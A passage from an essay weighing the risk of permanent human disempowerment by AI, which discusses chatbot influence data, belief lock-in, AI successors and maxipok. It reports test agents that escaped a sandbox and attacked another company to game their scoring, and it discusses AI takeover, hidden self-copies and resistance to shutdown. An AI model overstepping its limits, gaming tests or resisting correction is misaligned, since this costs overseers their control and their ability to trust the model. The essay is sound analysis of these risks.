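| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Evidence that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Evidence that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018% |
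| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

The team found no confirmed case of a user adopting value judgements that weren't their own. They think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, the highest rate in the table would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

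The ratings are less certain than they may appear. Over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe ones. The rates also need to be compared with how often other sources, such as friends, newspapers and horoscopes, mislead people.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of person giving feedback had changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trained its models on short-term approval could make the problem worse without meaning to.

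None of this measures humanity's influence over civilisation. A user who has let a chatbot write his love letters can stop, and he still votes and earns a wage. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a possible link to gradual disempowerment: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values.

### Can false beliefs lock in?

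Chatbots learn from what people write, and people then learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. They use "lock-in" to mean a belief becoming dominant and irreversible, which is narrower than in the accounts discussed earlier.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps making new, slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI combines the users' opinions and reports the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They then repeat those opinions to the AI, which counts them again.

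Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. False beliefs lock in if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The product on the left is the factor by which each round trip multiplies the weight of old opinions. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, so after ten round trips the old opinions count 38 times as much as they did at first. New measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, too slowly to offset this growth, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so old opinions fade and the group finds the truth.

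Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so having millions of users may not make the condition easy to meet. Fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, would also counteract the loop.

They then simulated the process in text. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and another copy played an expert who could see all their opinions. In the run on the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, the group began in two camps and was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can occur in a simulation designed to include it. However, the simulated people were told how far to trust the expert, and unlike real people, they didn't argue with one another or leave the group.

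Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases it grew over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so a fall after its release is only weak evidence that people's beliefs had narrowed, and even weaker evidence that the narrowing was irreversible.

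### How much work people have handed over

The fastest documented delegation to AI is inside the AI companies, and nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, made them about four times as productive, which the paper says is probably an overstatement. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, that model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less.

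Elsewhere the expected change is slower. A panel of experts whose forecasts Portfolio summarises predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030. The public's median guess was 10 per cent. Assistance here includes asking a chatbot to tidy up an email, so it is a poor measure of who makes decisions.

These figures describe how much work people give to AI and how well it performs. A permanent loss of control depends on whether people could take the work back, which none of the figures measures. A company that uses AI for most of its coding but keeps engineers who understand the code is much safer than one that uses AI for half its coding but has dismissed the engineers who understood it.

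### Agents that acted without authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get round it.

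The incident is evidence for part of the argument that AI could take over. Hundreds of agents worked together and used unauthorised means just to get a good test result. Before 2026, sceptics could reasonably say that such behaviour was confined to toy environments, but they no longer can.

The attack was still a local loss of control, since people discovered and investigated it and the agents did not gain lasting power over anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest of the path. Here, the missing steps include keeping outside resources, resisting removal, and leaving people with no realistic way to recover. But incidents become public only if somebody notices them, so the known cases can't show that every such attempt fails.

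How far an incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the incident was in a world heading for disaster than in a safe one. Suppose someone puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent. They think an incident like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if the world is heading for that outcome, and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Their estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. Someone who had thought the incident nearly impossible in a safe world should raise their estimate much more.

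### What would change the estimates

Better evidence would be observations that are common on a path to permanent disempowerment and rare otherwise, or the reverse. An observation three times as likely on such a path as otherwise would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 25 per cent, and one a third as likely would lower the same estimate to under 4 per cent.

The most useful evidence would probably be whether institutions take work back from AI when delegation goes badly. Suppose a government lets AI assess benefit claims and the system makes serious mistakes. Researchers could record whether officials took the work back, how long it took, what it cost, and whether enough trained staff remained to do it. If organisations regularly reversed such decisions, even when rivals kept using AI, that would count against the claim that competition makes delegation irreversible. Repeated failures would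 support the claim, especially if officials wanted to take the work back but couldn't. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes at 25 to 35 years even with the usual safeguards, but only real cases could show whether skills decay that fast.

An AI agent that steals a test answer and then stops is much less worrying than one that hides copies of itself or interferes with the people shutting it down. Estimates of the risk should rise if hiding copies or interfering with shutdown becomes common outside tests designed to provoke it, and fall if capable agents accept correction even when they have a good chance of avoiding it.

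To study the slower routes, outside researchers could repeat the chatbot study across several companies and follow the same people for years. It would be reassuring if users became harder to mislead with experience, or if companies gave up some user approval to protect them. A study that tracked beliefs directly could also test whether opinions that narrow after a new model's release widen again later.

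Forecasters can be more useful on questions that will be settled within their lifetimes. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such a slide would not be permanent disempowerment, but people will be able to score the forecast in 2040 and give less weight to anyone who did badly on a whole set of such forecasts.

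## Whether a future outside human control would be worse

A survey may report one figure for both extinction and disempowerment, but calling each of them a catastrophe requires a different argument. If every human died and nothing replaced them, the future would be empty, which most people would call a great loss. Machines that took over, however, would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling that a long-run catastrophe requires judging that their civilisation would be much worse than the one humans would have built. Carlsmith makes this judgement in his sixth premise, with 95 per cent confidence.

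A violent takeover would be terrible for the people alive at the time, whatever came later. The disagreement is about whether the millions of years after that would be worse without human control.

### MacAskill's comparison

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill answers critics who think nobody can predict how good a future civilisation will be. They still see a long-run reason to prevent extinction, because they think any civilisation is better than none. They may also want to prevent AI takeover, but MacAskill replies that their view gives them no long-run reason to, since they can't predict that a civilisation run by AI would be worse.

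Anyone who thinks a future outside human control would be worse is comparing two kinds of civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but reject one between, for example, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. In both cases, an event this century would affect how good civilisation is for a very long time.

One reply is that human-run futures would resemble each other far more than they would resemble AI-run ones. MacAskill accepts that this may be true but thinks human-run futures still vary dramatically in value. His argument is about consistency. He doesn't use it to claim that AI-run futures would be good, and he suspects most readers will think they would be worse. Someone could also be confident that either of two human-run futures would be better than an AI-run one without knowing which of the two is better, but they would need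 a reason for that confidence.

Changing one thing about the AI guardian from the five earlier cases, so that it never gives power back, helps to separate the possible reasons. The guardian keeps everyone safe, healthy, prosperous and free in their private lives, and it makes every major decision about where civilisation goes.

### Are human values easy to miss?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its rulers have inherited human morality reliably and in detail, including the principles by which people revise it.

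Yudkowsky supports this with examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether those feelings are about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He admits he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

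These cases treat some values as factors in a product. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten things that matter. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth is worth 0.9 if its total value is the average of the scores, but nothing if it is their product. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value would be this destructive if it were missing, but not that every value would.

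An intelligent machine would not necessarily notice a mistake in its goals, because it would use those same goals to judge them. It might also have no need for boredom as people know it. Any effective agent has to try new things for a while to find out what works, but most possible agents would then keep doing the best thing they had found. On this account, wanting novelty for its own sake is an accident of human evolution.

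Some people find this concern parochial. They can imagine a galaxy of beings who are nothing like humans and who find great value in their own pursuits, and see no reason to impose human tastes on it. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy and expects one if things go well. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make them without regard for variety.

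The paperclip example may make the case look stronger than it is. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect little value from AI-run futures because they picture unaligned AI as alien or as having random preferences. But developers don't choose minds at random. In an essay on the fragility of value, Carlsmith considers systems that are trained to be helpful, harmless and honest but end up with slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear that such systems would create a worthless world.

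The kind of mistake in the machine's values also matters. Let U be a complete measure of human value, and let W be an unrelated goal that can never be worth more than one unit. A machine that maximises U + W will give up at most one unit of U to get more of W. If the best possible future scores 1,000 on U, the machine will deliver at least 999. Adding a small unrelated goal therefore does little harm, but leaving out a human value could be ruinous. *On the fragility of values* concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the fragility lies in specifying them.

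Carlsmith thinks the worry depends heavily on how strongly an AI guardian optimizes for its goals. Suppose the guardian values people's reports of happiness instead of their happiness. At first, better schools and hospitals improve both. Once the guardian has exhausted such measures, it can raise the reports further only by changing what people say, without making them happier. A guardian that stopped before that point might do very well. Carlsmith leaves open whether a superintelligent system would stop, and whether agents with different starting values would agree if they reflected long enough.

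Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. If slightly different values lead to very different futures, and people's values still differ slightly after reflection, then a future designed to be perfect for your neighbour might be nearly worthless to you. Dividing power among several rulers may not help. If one fills its share of the universe with paperclips and another fills its share with staples, someone who values neither has gained nothing. Carlsmith knows that many people expect a balance of power to produce a better result, but he hasn't yet found a strong explanation of why it would.

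The fragility of value is therefore a reason to distrust a guardian whose values nobody can fully check, rather than a direct argument for keeping humans in charge. A pleasant first century would be only modest evidence that its values were complete, because a missing value might not matter until the guardian had much more power to reshape the world. But the argument doesn't apply to a guardian that really has inherited human values in full. Yudkowsky himself describes one approach to alignment as building a sovereign AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and that would let no human stop it. Carlsmith's impression is that Yudkowsky advises against attempting this mainly because it is too difficult.

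### Might the machines be good successors?

Christiano accepts much of this but doubts that every unaligned AI would waste the future. He thinks a universe full of successful AI systems could be good either because the systems do what humans want or because they pursue their own goals and create something valuable anyway. He tentatively guesses that the second possibility recovers about 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, but adds that more thought could move his estimate down to zero or above 90 per cent.

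If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, Christiano's guess makes the unaligned future worth 25 on average. The loss is 75 per cent of the loss from extinction. Greaves considered two thresholds for an existential catastrophe, 50 per cent and 90 per cent, and this loss meets only the lower one. At the top of Christiano's range, the loss would meet neither.

Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than that. The average unaligned AI falls far short of this, but Christiano is interested in whether some kinds would pass, and which.

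Christiano's argument that some would pass relies on the golden rule. Most people think it wrong to harm foreigners for their own country's gain, and he feels much the same about aliens. In his thought experiment, engineers simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, then hand it control of the real world. Its members would be unaligned, since nobody designed them to serve human wishes. But if they arose in much the same way as humans did, it is hard to say why their future should be worth less than ours. Christiano regards this as a hopeless way to build AI in practice. The example shows that an unaligned civilisation need not be worthless, but it is little guide to the value of systems that companies train to do useful work.

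He also warns against the opposite error of thinking of AI systems as humanity's children and feeling obliged to welcome whatever they choose. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy and maximising some descendant of profit. Whether a system deserves kind treatment is also a separate question from whether it would do good with power. A machine might deserve protection because it can suffer, and still fill the universe with something pointless. Companies will be able to build systems that seem lovable, which will make these questions easier to confuse.

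The guardian would probably count as a good successor, since it is benevolent by definition. Christiano would still prefer AI that leaves humans in charge, because they could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people would produce a future worth 40 on their own, and a proposed guardian is equally likely to produce one worth 80 or 20. Handing over power permanently is worth 50 on average. If people could instead try the guardian, find out which kind it was and take power back from the bad kind, they would get 80 half the time and 40 the other half, or 60 on average. In this example, making the handover irreversible lowers its average value by 10, but a permanent guardian is still better than none.

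If good successors are possible, developers can also work on something besides control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests that people aim for human control partly because it seems much easier than teaching AI what is morally good. But some traits that lead to good outcomes might be about as easy to train as obedience, and they would still be useful if obedience failed.

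### Does self-government matter in itself?

Neither fragility nor the value of keeping options open is a reason to object to a guardian that is certain to do everything well. Someone who still objects probably thinks that people should govern themselves even if they do it less well. MacAskill says in *Better Futures* that he won't discuss whether reaching a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good result.

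If a kind and clever relative made all of an adult's decisions better than she would, many people would say that she had lost something important. The guardian differs from this relative because it makes only collective decisions and leaves private ones alone. Most people have almost no influence over collective decisions today, so each person would lose very little, even though humanity as a whole would lose a great deal.

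A reader who replied to *On the fragility of values* claimed that people value autonomy only for what it brings them, not for its own sake. If so, people would lose nothing they value under a benevolent guardian that provided all those benefits. People have fought for national independence even when they expected to be poorer afterwards, which is some evidence against the claim. But they may also have feared that foreign rulers would eventually treat them badly, a fear that doesn't apply to a guardian assumed to be benevolent.

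Self-government could also matter for its own sake without making the human-run future better overall. If a human-run future is worth 60 in welfare and the guardian's is worth 80, self-government would have to be worth more than 20 to reverse the ranking. Some people would reject this calculation and say that humanity has a right to govern itself which no amount of welfare can outweigh. That is a coherent reason not to build the guardian, but it doesn't establish that the guardian's future would be a catastrophe, because Greaves's definition depends on how the futures compare in value, not on whether someone wronged people in bringing them about.

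The objection also applies to human rulers. A benevolent world dictator would deny people self-government as completely as the machine does. If everyone alive freely voted to create the guardian, they would arguably have governed themselves, but their descendants would have had no say.

Carlsmith considers whether a sufficiently virtuous AI would avoid any takeover out of respect for fairness, legitimacy and pluralism. He is not sure that it would, because a very powerful system with many options might find a way to take power without breaking any of its own rules. Anyone who thinks that benevolence includes letting people run their own affairs will find the idea of a benevolent takeover close to contradictory.

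### How well would humans do?

These comparisons all depend on what humans would do with control, and MacAskill is not optimistic. He suggests that if humanity avoids catastrophe this century, people should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. He and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Humans could also do serious harm. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous systems and mistreating harmless ones. Control is part of the difficulty, because shaping a mind to serve others reliably looks rather like servitude, not just good engineering, if that mind can feel.

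A human dictator might be worse than a careless majority. MacAskill writes in a Forethought essay that the people most likely to win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that one of them might torture his enemies for entertainment. Under one ruler, people with different moral views would also lose the chance to make bargains that could give each side most of what it cared about.

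If a human-run future scores less than 10 out of 100, the guardian only has to reach 10 to be better. This is the most serious argument in the guardian's favour. But MacAskill's estimate is low because he thinks a very good future is a small target that people probably won't aim at accurately. An AI would face the same small target, so anyone who uses his pessimism about humans to defend AI rule needs a separate reason to think the AI would aim better. We supplied that reason for the guardian by calling it benevolent, but it would be harder to give one for a real system.

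Machines could also produce a future worse than an empty one. If pain were an efficient way to motivate workers, machine rulers indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of artificial workers that felt pain. Human rulers might do the same through ignorance or indifference, but some people would have a reason to object and could act on it if they still had influence.

### Why some lock-in is desirable

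People who don't want any ruler, human or artificial, to settle the future badly may want to settle some things themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, for example, that it might be good to guarantee basic human rights for a very long time. It also mentions weapons powerful enough to destroy civilisation. Many groups would agree that these must never be used, so a ban that lapses every few centuries isn't enough. A society may also need some permanent protection to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

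Even people who don't know what they want have a reason to value some stability. If they left the big decisions to later generations, they would still need to protect the conditions in which those generations could think. Stability could also help rivals cooperate, since countries that distrust each other's promises could rely on jointly built AI systems to enforce a compromise.

The argument for locking in values to keep out worse ones is dangerous because any side can use it. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in your values can seem reckless if a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. Either side, trying to prevent what it sees as a catastrophe, might cause what the other sees as one.

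The protection also has to be strong. An agency meant to ensure that nobody ever builds an AI system capable of taking over would have to know what every large computer is doing, be able to overrule any government, and resist bribes, hacking and changes in public mood for as long as the danger lasts. Whoever captured it would have most of what they needed for permanent rule. This is a version of Hanson's warning that a power strong enough to prevent lock-in could impose it.

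Refusing to create the agency isn't automatically safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world without it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under a permanent tyranny, and that creating the agency removes this risk but carries a one-time 5 per cent chance that a tyrant captures it. Without the agency, the cumulative risk of tyranny stays below 5 per cent for about 51 years and exceeds it after that. If the agency also has a small chance of capture every year, creating it may never become the safer choice. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people would have to decide without knowing them.

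### Leaving only approved routes open

One possible solution is the kind of institution mentioned earlier, which can change only through a few approved routes such as voting and moral reflection. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that building one may require some of the same procedures as locking in specific values. For example, resetting AI systems to their original state preserves bad rules as well as good ones.

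The main difficulty is whether voters may change the procedures for revising earlier decisions. If they can, one generation could vote to abolish voting and permanently install an AI guardian. If they can't, the founders have permanently decided how later generations may change their minds. Germany's constitution does this on a small scale by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Germans could still adopt a new constitution, but under an AI-enforced version that might be impossible.

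Approved routes can also remain formally open after they stop working, as in the earlier case where AI systems had formed voters' beliefs.

### The long reflection

Ord's proposal focuses more on the order in which humanity does things than on institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* describes it as having two stages. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. It would then hold a *long reflection*, in which people deliberated about what to do with the universe before committing themselves. This fits Yudkowsky's concern that values are easy to get wrong and Christiano's wish to keep options open, and it lets humans govern themselves in the meantime. The proposal does not include the guardian, though humanity might choose one at the end.

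Somebody has to decide when the period of moral reflection ends. A fixed date would be arbitrary, since nobody can know in advance how long moral philosophy takes. A majority vote might end the reflection because people were bored, or because one group had briefly become popular. Requiring unanimity would let one person prolong it forever. A panel of philosophers or AI systems might judge better than the public, but it would then hold enormous power, and people would need a way to remove it.

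The waiting period also needs a government. People who are already sure of the answer, as many religious and political movements are, have little reason to wait, and some of them could settle distant star systems while everyone else was still deliberating. Stopping them would require enforcement across all of civilisation. The reflection therefore depends on a powerful institution, and the dangers of such institutions are among the things people are supposed to be reflecting on. That institution would also have a motive to say that more reflection was necessary.

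### Viatopia

MacAskill's term *viatopia* means a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In *Better Futures* he suggests that existential risk would be very low in such a state, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) complains that hardly anyone has offered a positive vision of life after superintelligence, and proposes viatopia as the aim. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims for a particular ideal society and has a bad record. In the version that Forethought published, he notes that the long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

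A guardian that made all the major decisions itself would fail this test, even if its decisions were excellent. One that only prevented catastrophes and left other decisions to people might pass.

Viatopia is easy to accept because its definition is so general, but that also makes it hard to use. Two governments could both claim to be on track towards a near-best future, and an observer would find it hard to tell which was right because the definition doesn't say what that future contains. MacAskill left the concrete details to later essays. The four features he lists can also conflict, because keeping existential risk very low may mean closing off some possible futures and suppressing some moral views.

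In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he suggests two ways to start. The country leading in AI could pause development for one month, after which its leaders could extend the pause if they needed longer, with better information and better AI advice to guide them. Alternatively, it could invite every other country to a convention that has one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might agree only on a temporary one, to last a year until they renegotiate. Deliberation could then take months or thousands of years, depending on how much they needed. This would use lock-in escape velocity for a better purpose, since a little reflection would secure time for more.

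One reader replied that people who favour fast technological progress would see a renewable one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, so they might oppose even the first month. Watts also applied his point about changing motives here. People who are reflecting may decide to stop, so a little reflection is not guaranteed to lead to more. He added that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, looks very much like a society sliding into lock-in.

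A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that the public or the AI companies would agree to slow down before someone made irreversible changes. Another asked whether society should ever stop reflecting, or should treat every answer as provisional even after aeons. Treating every answer as provisional would remove the need to decide when reflection is over, but a society that did so forever could never take an irreversible step, such as sending settlers to galaxies too distant to recall them from. Enforcing that rule permanently would itself lock in a decision, but without enforcement the first group to break the rule would make the choice for everyone.

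## The case for and against putting this risk first

People who want humanity to keep the ability to steer its future must still decide how much effort that deserves, when the same money and talent could prevent pandemics or relieve poverty. The basic argument for giving it priority multiplies four numbers:

benefit of extra work = p × f × s × d

Here p is the probability of a loss of control, f is the fraction of that probability the work would remove, s is the share of civilisation's value that disappears while control is lost, and d is the share of the future during which control is lost.

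Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of control has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would permanently destroy 60 per cent of the future's value. Work that removes a hundredth of that risk then saves 0.03 per cent of the future's value on average. A war might have a 20 per cent chance of happening and destroy everything of value for 100 years out of a possible billion. Removing a hundredth of the war risk saves about 1.5 million times less, even though the war is four times as likely and worse while it lasts, because its damage ends after 100 years. Anyone who doubts that a loss of control would be permanent, or who cares much less about the distant future, can therefore reject the case for putting this risk first without disputing anything about AI.

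### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom turned this reasoning into the maxipok rule, under which altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. On his cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best and accepts that there are other moral goals. He recommends it because altruism is scarce and easily wasted on projects that feel good but achieve little. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so every action's worst case includes existential catastrophe, and maximin would imply that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can.

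Under maxipok, cutting the risk of permanent disempowerment by one percentage point counts exactly as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one point, as long as the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says only that the existential catastrophes people survive are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, but maxipok treats them as equally bad because it sorts outcomes only into OK and not OK. With Greaves's 50 per cent threshold, the rule also gives a loss of 51 per cent of the future's value the same weight as extinction, and a loss of 49 per cent no weight at all.

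### Extinction or disempowerment?

To choose between the two risks, people have to estimate what would follow each. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives roughly even odds that another species would rebuild civilisation after human extinction and, if none did, roughly even odds that aliens would settle our region. If both chances are a half, the probability that the region stays empty is ½ × ½, or a quarter. If the successors would do as well as humans, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is then worth a quarter of what it would be worth if extinction were certain to leave the region empty.

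After an AI takeover, machines would probably occupy the region, so the size of the loss depends on how good their civilisation is. The table sets the value of a human-run future at 100, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing everything is worth 1. The two values for an AI-run future are illustrative. The lower matches Christiano's tentative guess, and the higher is about where he would start to call an AI a good successor.

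| Outcome | Value of what follows | Worth of a one-point cut in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, nobody replaces humans | 0 | 1.00 |
| Extinction, possible successors as good as humans | 75 | 0.25 |
| Permanent disempowerment, AI-run future worth 25 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Permanent disempowerment, AI-run future worth 90 | 90 | 0.10 |

Preventing disempowerment and preventing extinction are equally valuable per point if the AI-run future is worth 75. Preventing disempowerment is three times as valuable if that future is worth 25, and less than half as valuable if it is worth 90.

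This break-even point falls if the other successors would do worse than humans. If they would do half as well, a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth about 0.63, and disempowerment matters more only if an AI-run future is worth less than about 38. Bostrom is more doubtful about successors than MacAskill. Bostrom thinks intelligence would be less likely to evolve again if the disaster also killed the great apes, and that a new intelligent species might lack the qualities people have reason to value. It might also take hundreds of millions of years to appear, which would use up much of Earth's remaining habitable time, though the delay matters less if most of the value lies in space.

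The extinction rows cover events such as a pandemic, which would leave no machines to carry on. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, the long-run loss would belong in the lower half of the table. For the people alive at the time, though, whether they survived would matter most.

### Are futures all or nothing?

MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), mainly because it ignores differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe. In their central example, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity with advanced bioweapons. Governments could remove the risk by forming a strong world government, but this would permanently entrench more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

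They split the value of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, x is the action, and b is doing nothing useful. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the example gives 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100), which is a gain of 1 and a loss of 5. Someone who followed maxipok would count only the gain and would support the world government.

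Maxipok would be safe to follow if such cases could not arise. That would be true if futures clustered either near zero value or near one very high value, and nothing people did could move a future out of these two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course, much as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his goals the same. A defender of Bostrom's view could answer that selfish wants take few resources to satisfy, so someone who owned a galaxy could devote nearly all of it to doing good, even with only a faint wish to do so. But that person might be mistaken about what is good and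 fill the galaxy with temples to a god. Some selfish wants also have no limit, as when many people each want to be the richest.

Another defence holds that value has a fairly low ceiling. If a hundred billion people were living freely and happily on a restored Earth, few would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, which suggests that such a world is already close to the best. If so, most futures that humanity survives might be close to the best too. However, suffering does not seem to be limited in the same way, since ten times as many tortured beings seem about ten times as bad. With around 10²² star systems within reach, even a minute chance of misery on that scale could outweigh everything good about survival, and people who accepted this view might have to favour extinction. A low ceiling also weakens the case for worrying about disempowerment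 in particular, because a comfortable world run by a benevolent machine might be close to the best as well.

The last defence is that the best use of resources may be worth thousands of times more than nearly any other likely use, so a future that doesn't use its resources that way would be almost worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimulus does. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right because the evidence comes from human experience and the question is about minds that nobody has encountered.

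They then give two arguments against Dichotomy that apply even if one of the three defences is partly correct. The more convincing one is that several groups may divide up the future. Suppose humans keep 30 per cent of the star systems and use them superbly, while machines turn the rest into something worthless. The future is then worth 30 out of 100, neither near zero nor near the best. Securing another 1 per cent of the star systems for humans would do as much good as cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point, yet it might not change the probability of existential catastrophe.

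Their other argument is that someone unsure whether futures are all or nothing should average that possibility with the alternatives, and the average will include many futures of middling value. The all-or-nothing possibility could dominate the average if far more were at stake in such a world, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that the same reasoning would give even more weight to views on which the best futures are billions of times better still, with no obvious place to stop.

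One reader replied that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules, and that an example in which it fails doesn't show that people would do better without it. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* lock-ins that take humanity away from the best futures leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value of those futures. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

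The strength of this reply depends on how common the milder lock-ins are, which nobody knows. If nine in ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95 per cent of the future's value and the tenth destroys half, the milder kind causes only about 6 per cent of the expected loss, and ignoring it would matter little. If the two kinds are equally common, the milder one causes about a third of the loss.

Another reader thought that rivals would find maxipok easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or institutions should last. This advantage is smaller for disempowerment than for extinction, because governments may disagree about whether a given arrangement disempowers anyone.

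MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a broader concern for "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a future that is 10 per cent worse would exactly meet this threshold. Permanent disempowerment would far exceed it on most of the estimates discussed earlier, but the grand challenges would also include questions such as who owns distant star systems and which rights digital minds have.

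### Do the effects wash out?

Many critics of longtermism accept that extinction is permanent but expect every other effect of present actions to fade. Empires and laws eventually end, and a reform that seems vital today may make no difference in 10,000 years.

MacAskill and Assadi observe that even if this were true, it would justify only a narrower rule than maxipok, that of maximising the chance that civilisation descended from humans survives. A machine civilisation would satisfy that rule, so the critics have to give up the long-run case for preventing an AI takeover as well as the effort to improve institutions.

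A simple calculation suggests why even a small chance of permanence matters. Suppose a bad arrangement makes the world 5 per cent worse, and this effect halves every thousand years. Added up over all time, the damage equals the loss of about 72 years of civilisation. If the effect never fades and civilisation lasts a billion years, the loss is 50 million years. A critic who is 99 per cent sure the effect will fade should still put the expected loss at about 500,000 years. But the calculation assumes people can tell which arrangements are bad. If they are as likely to make the distant future worse as better, the expected benefit of acting is zero, no matter how long the effects last.

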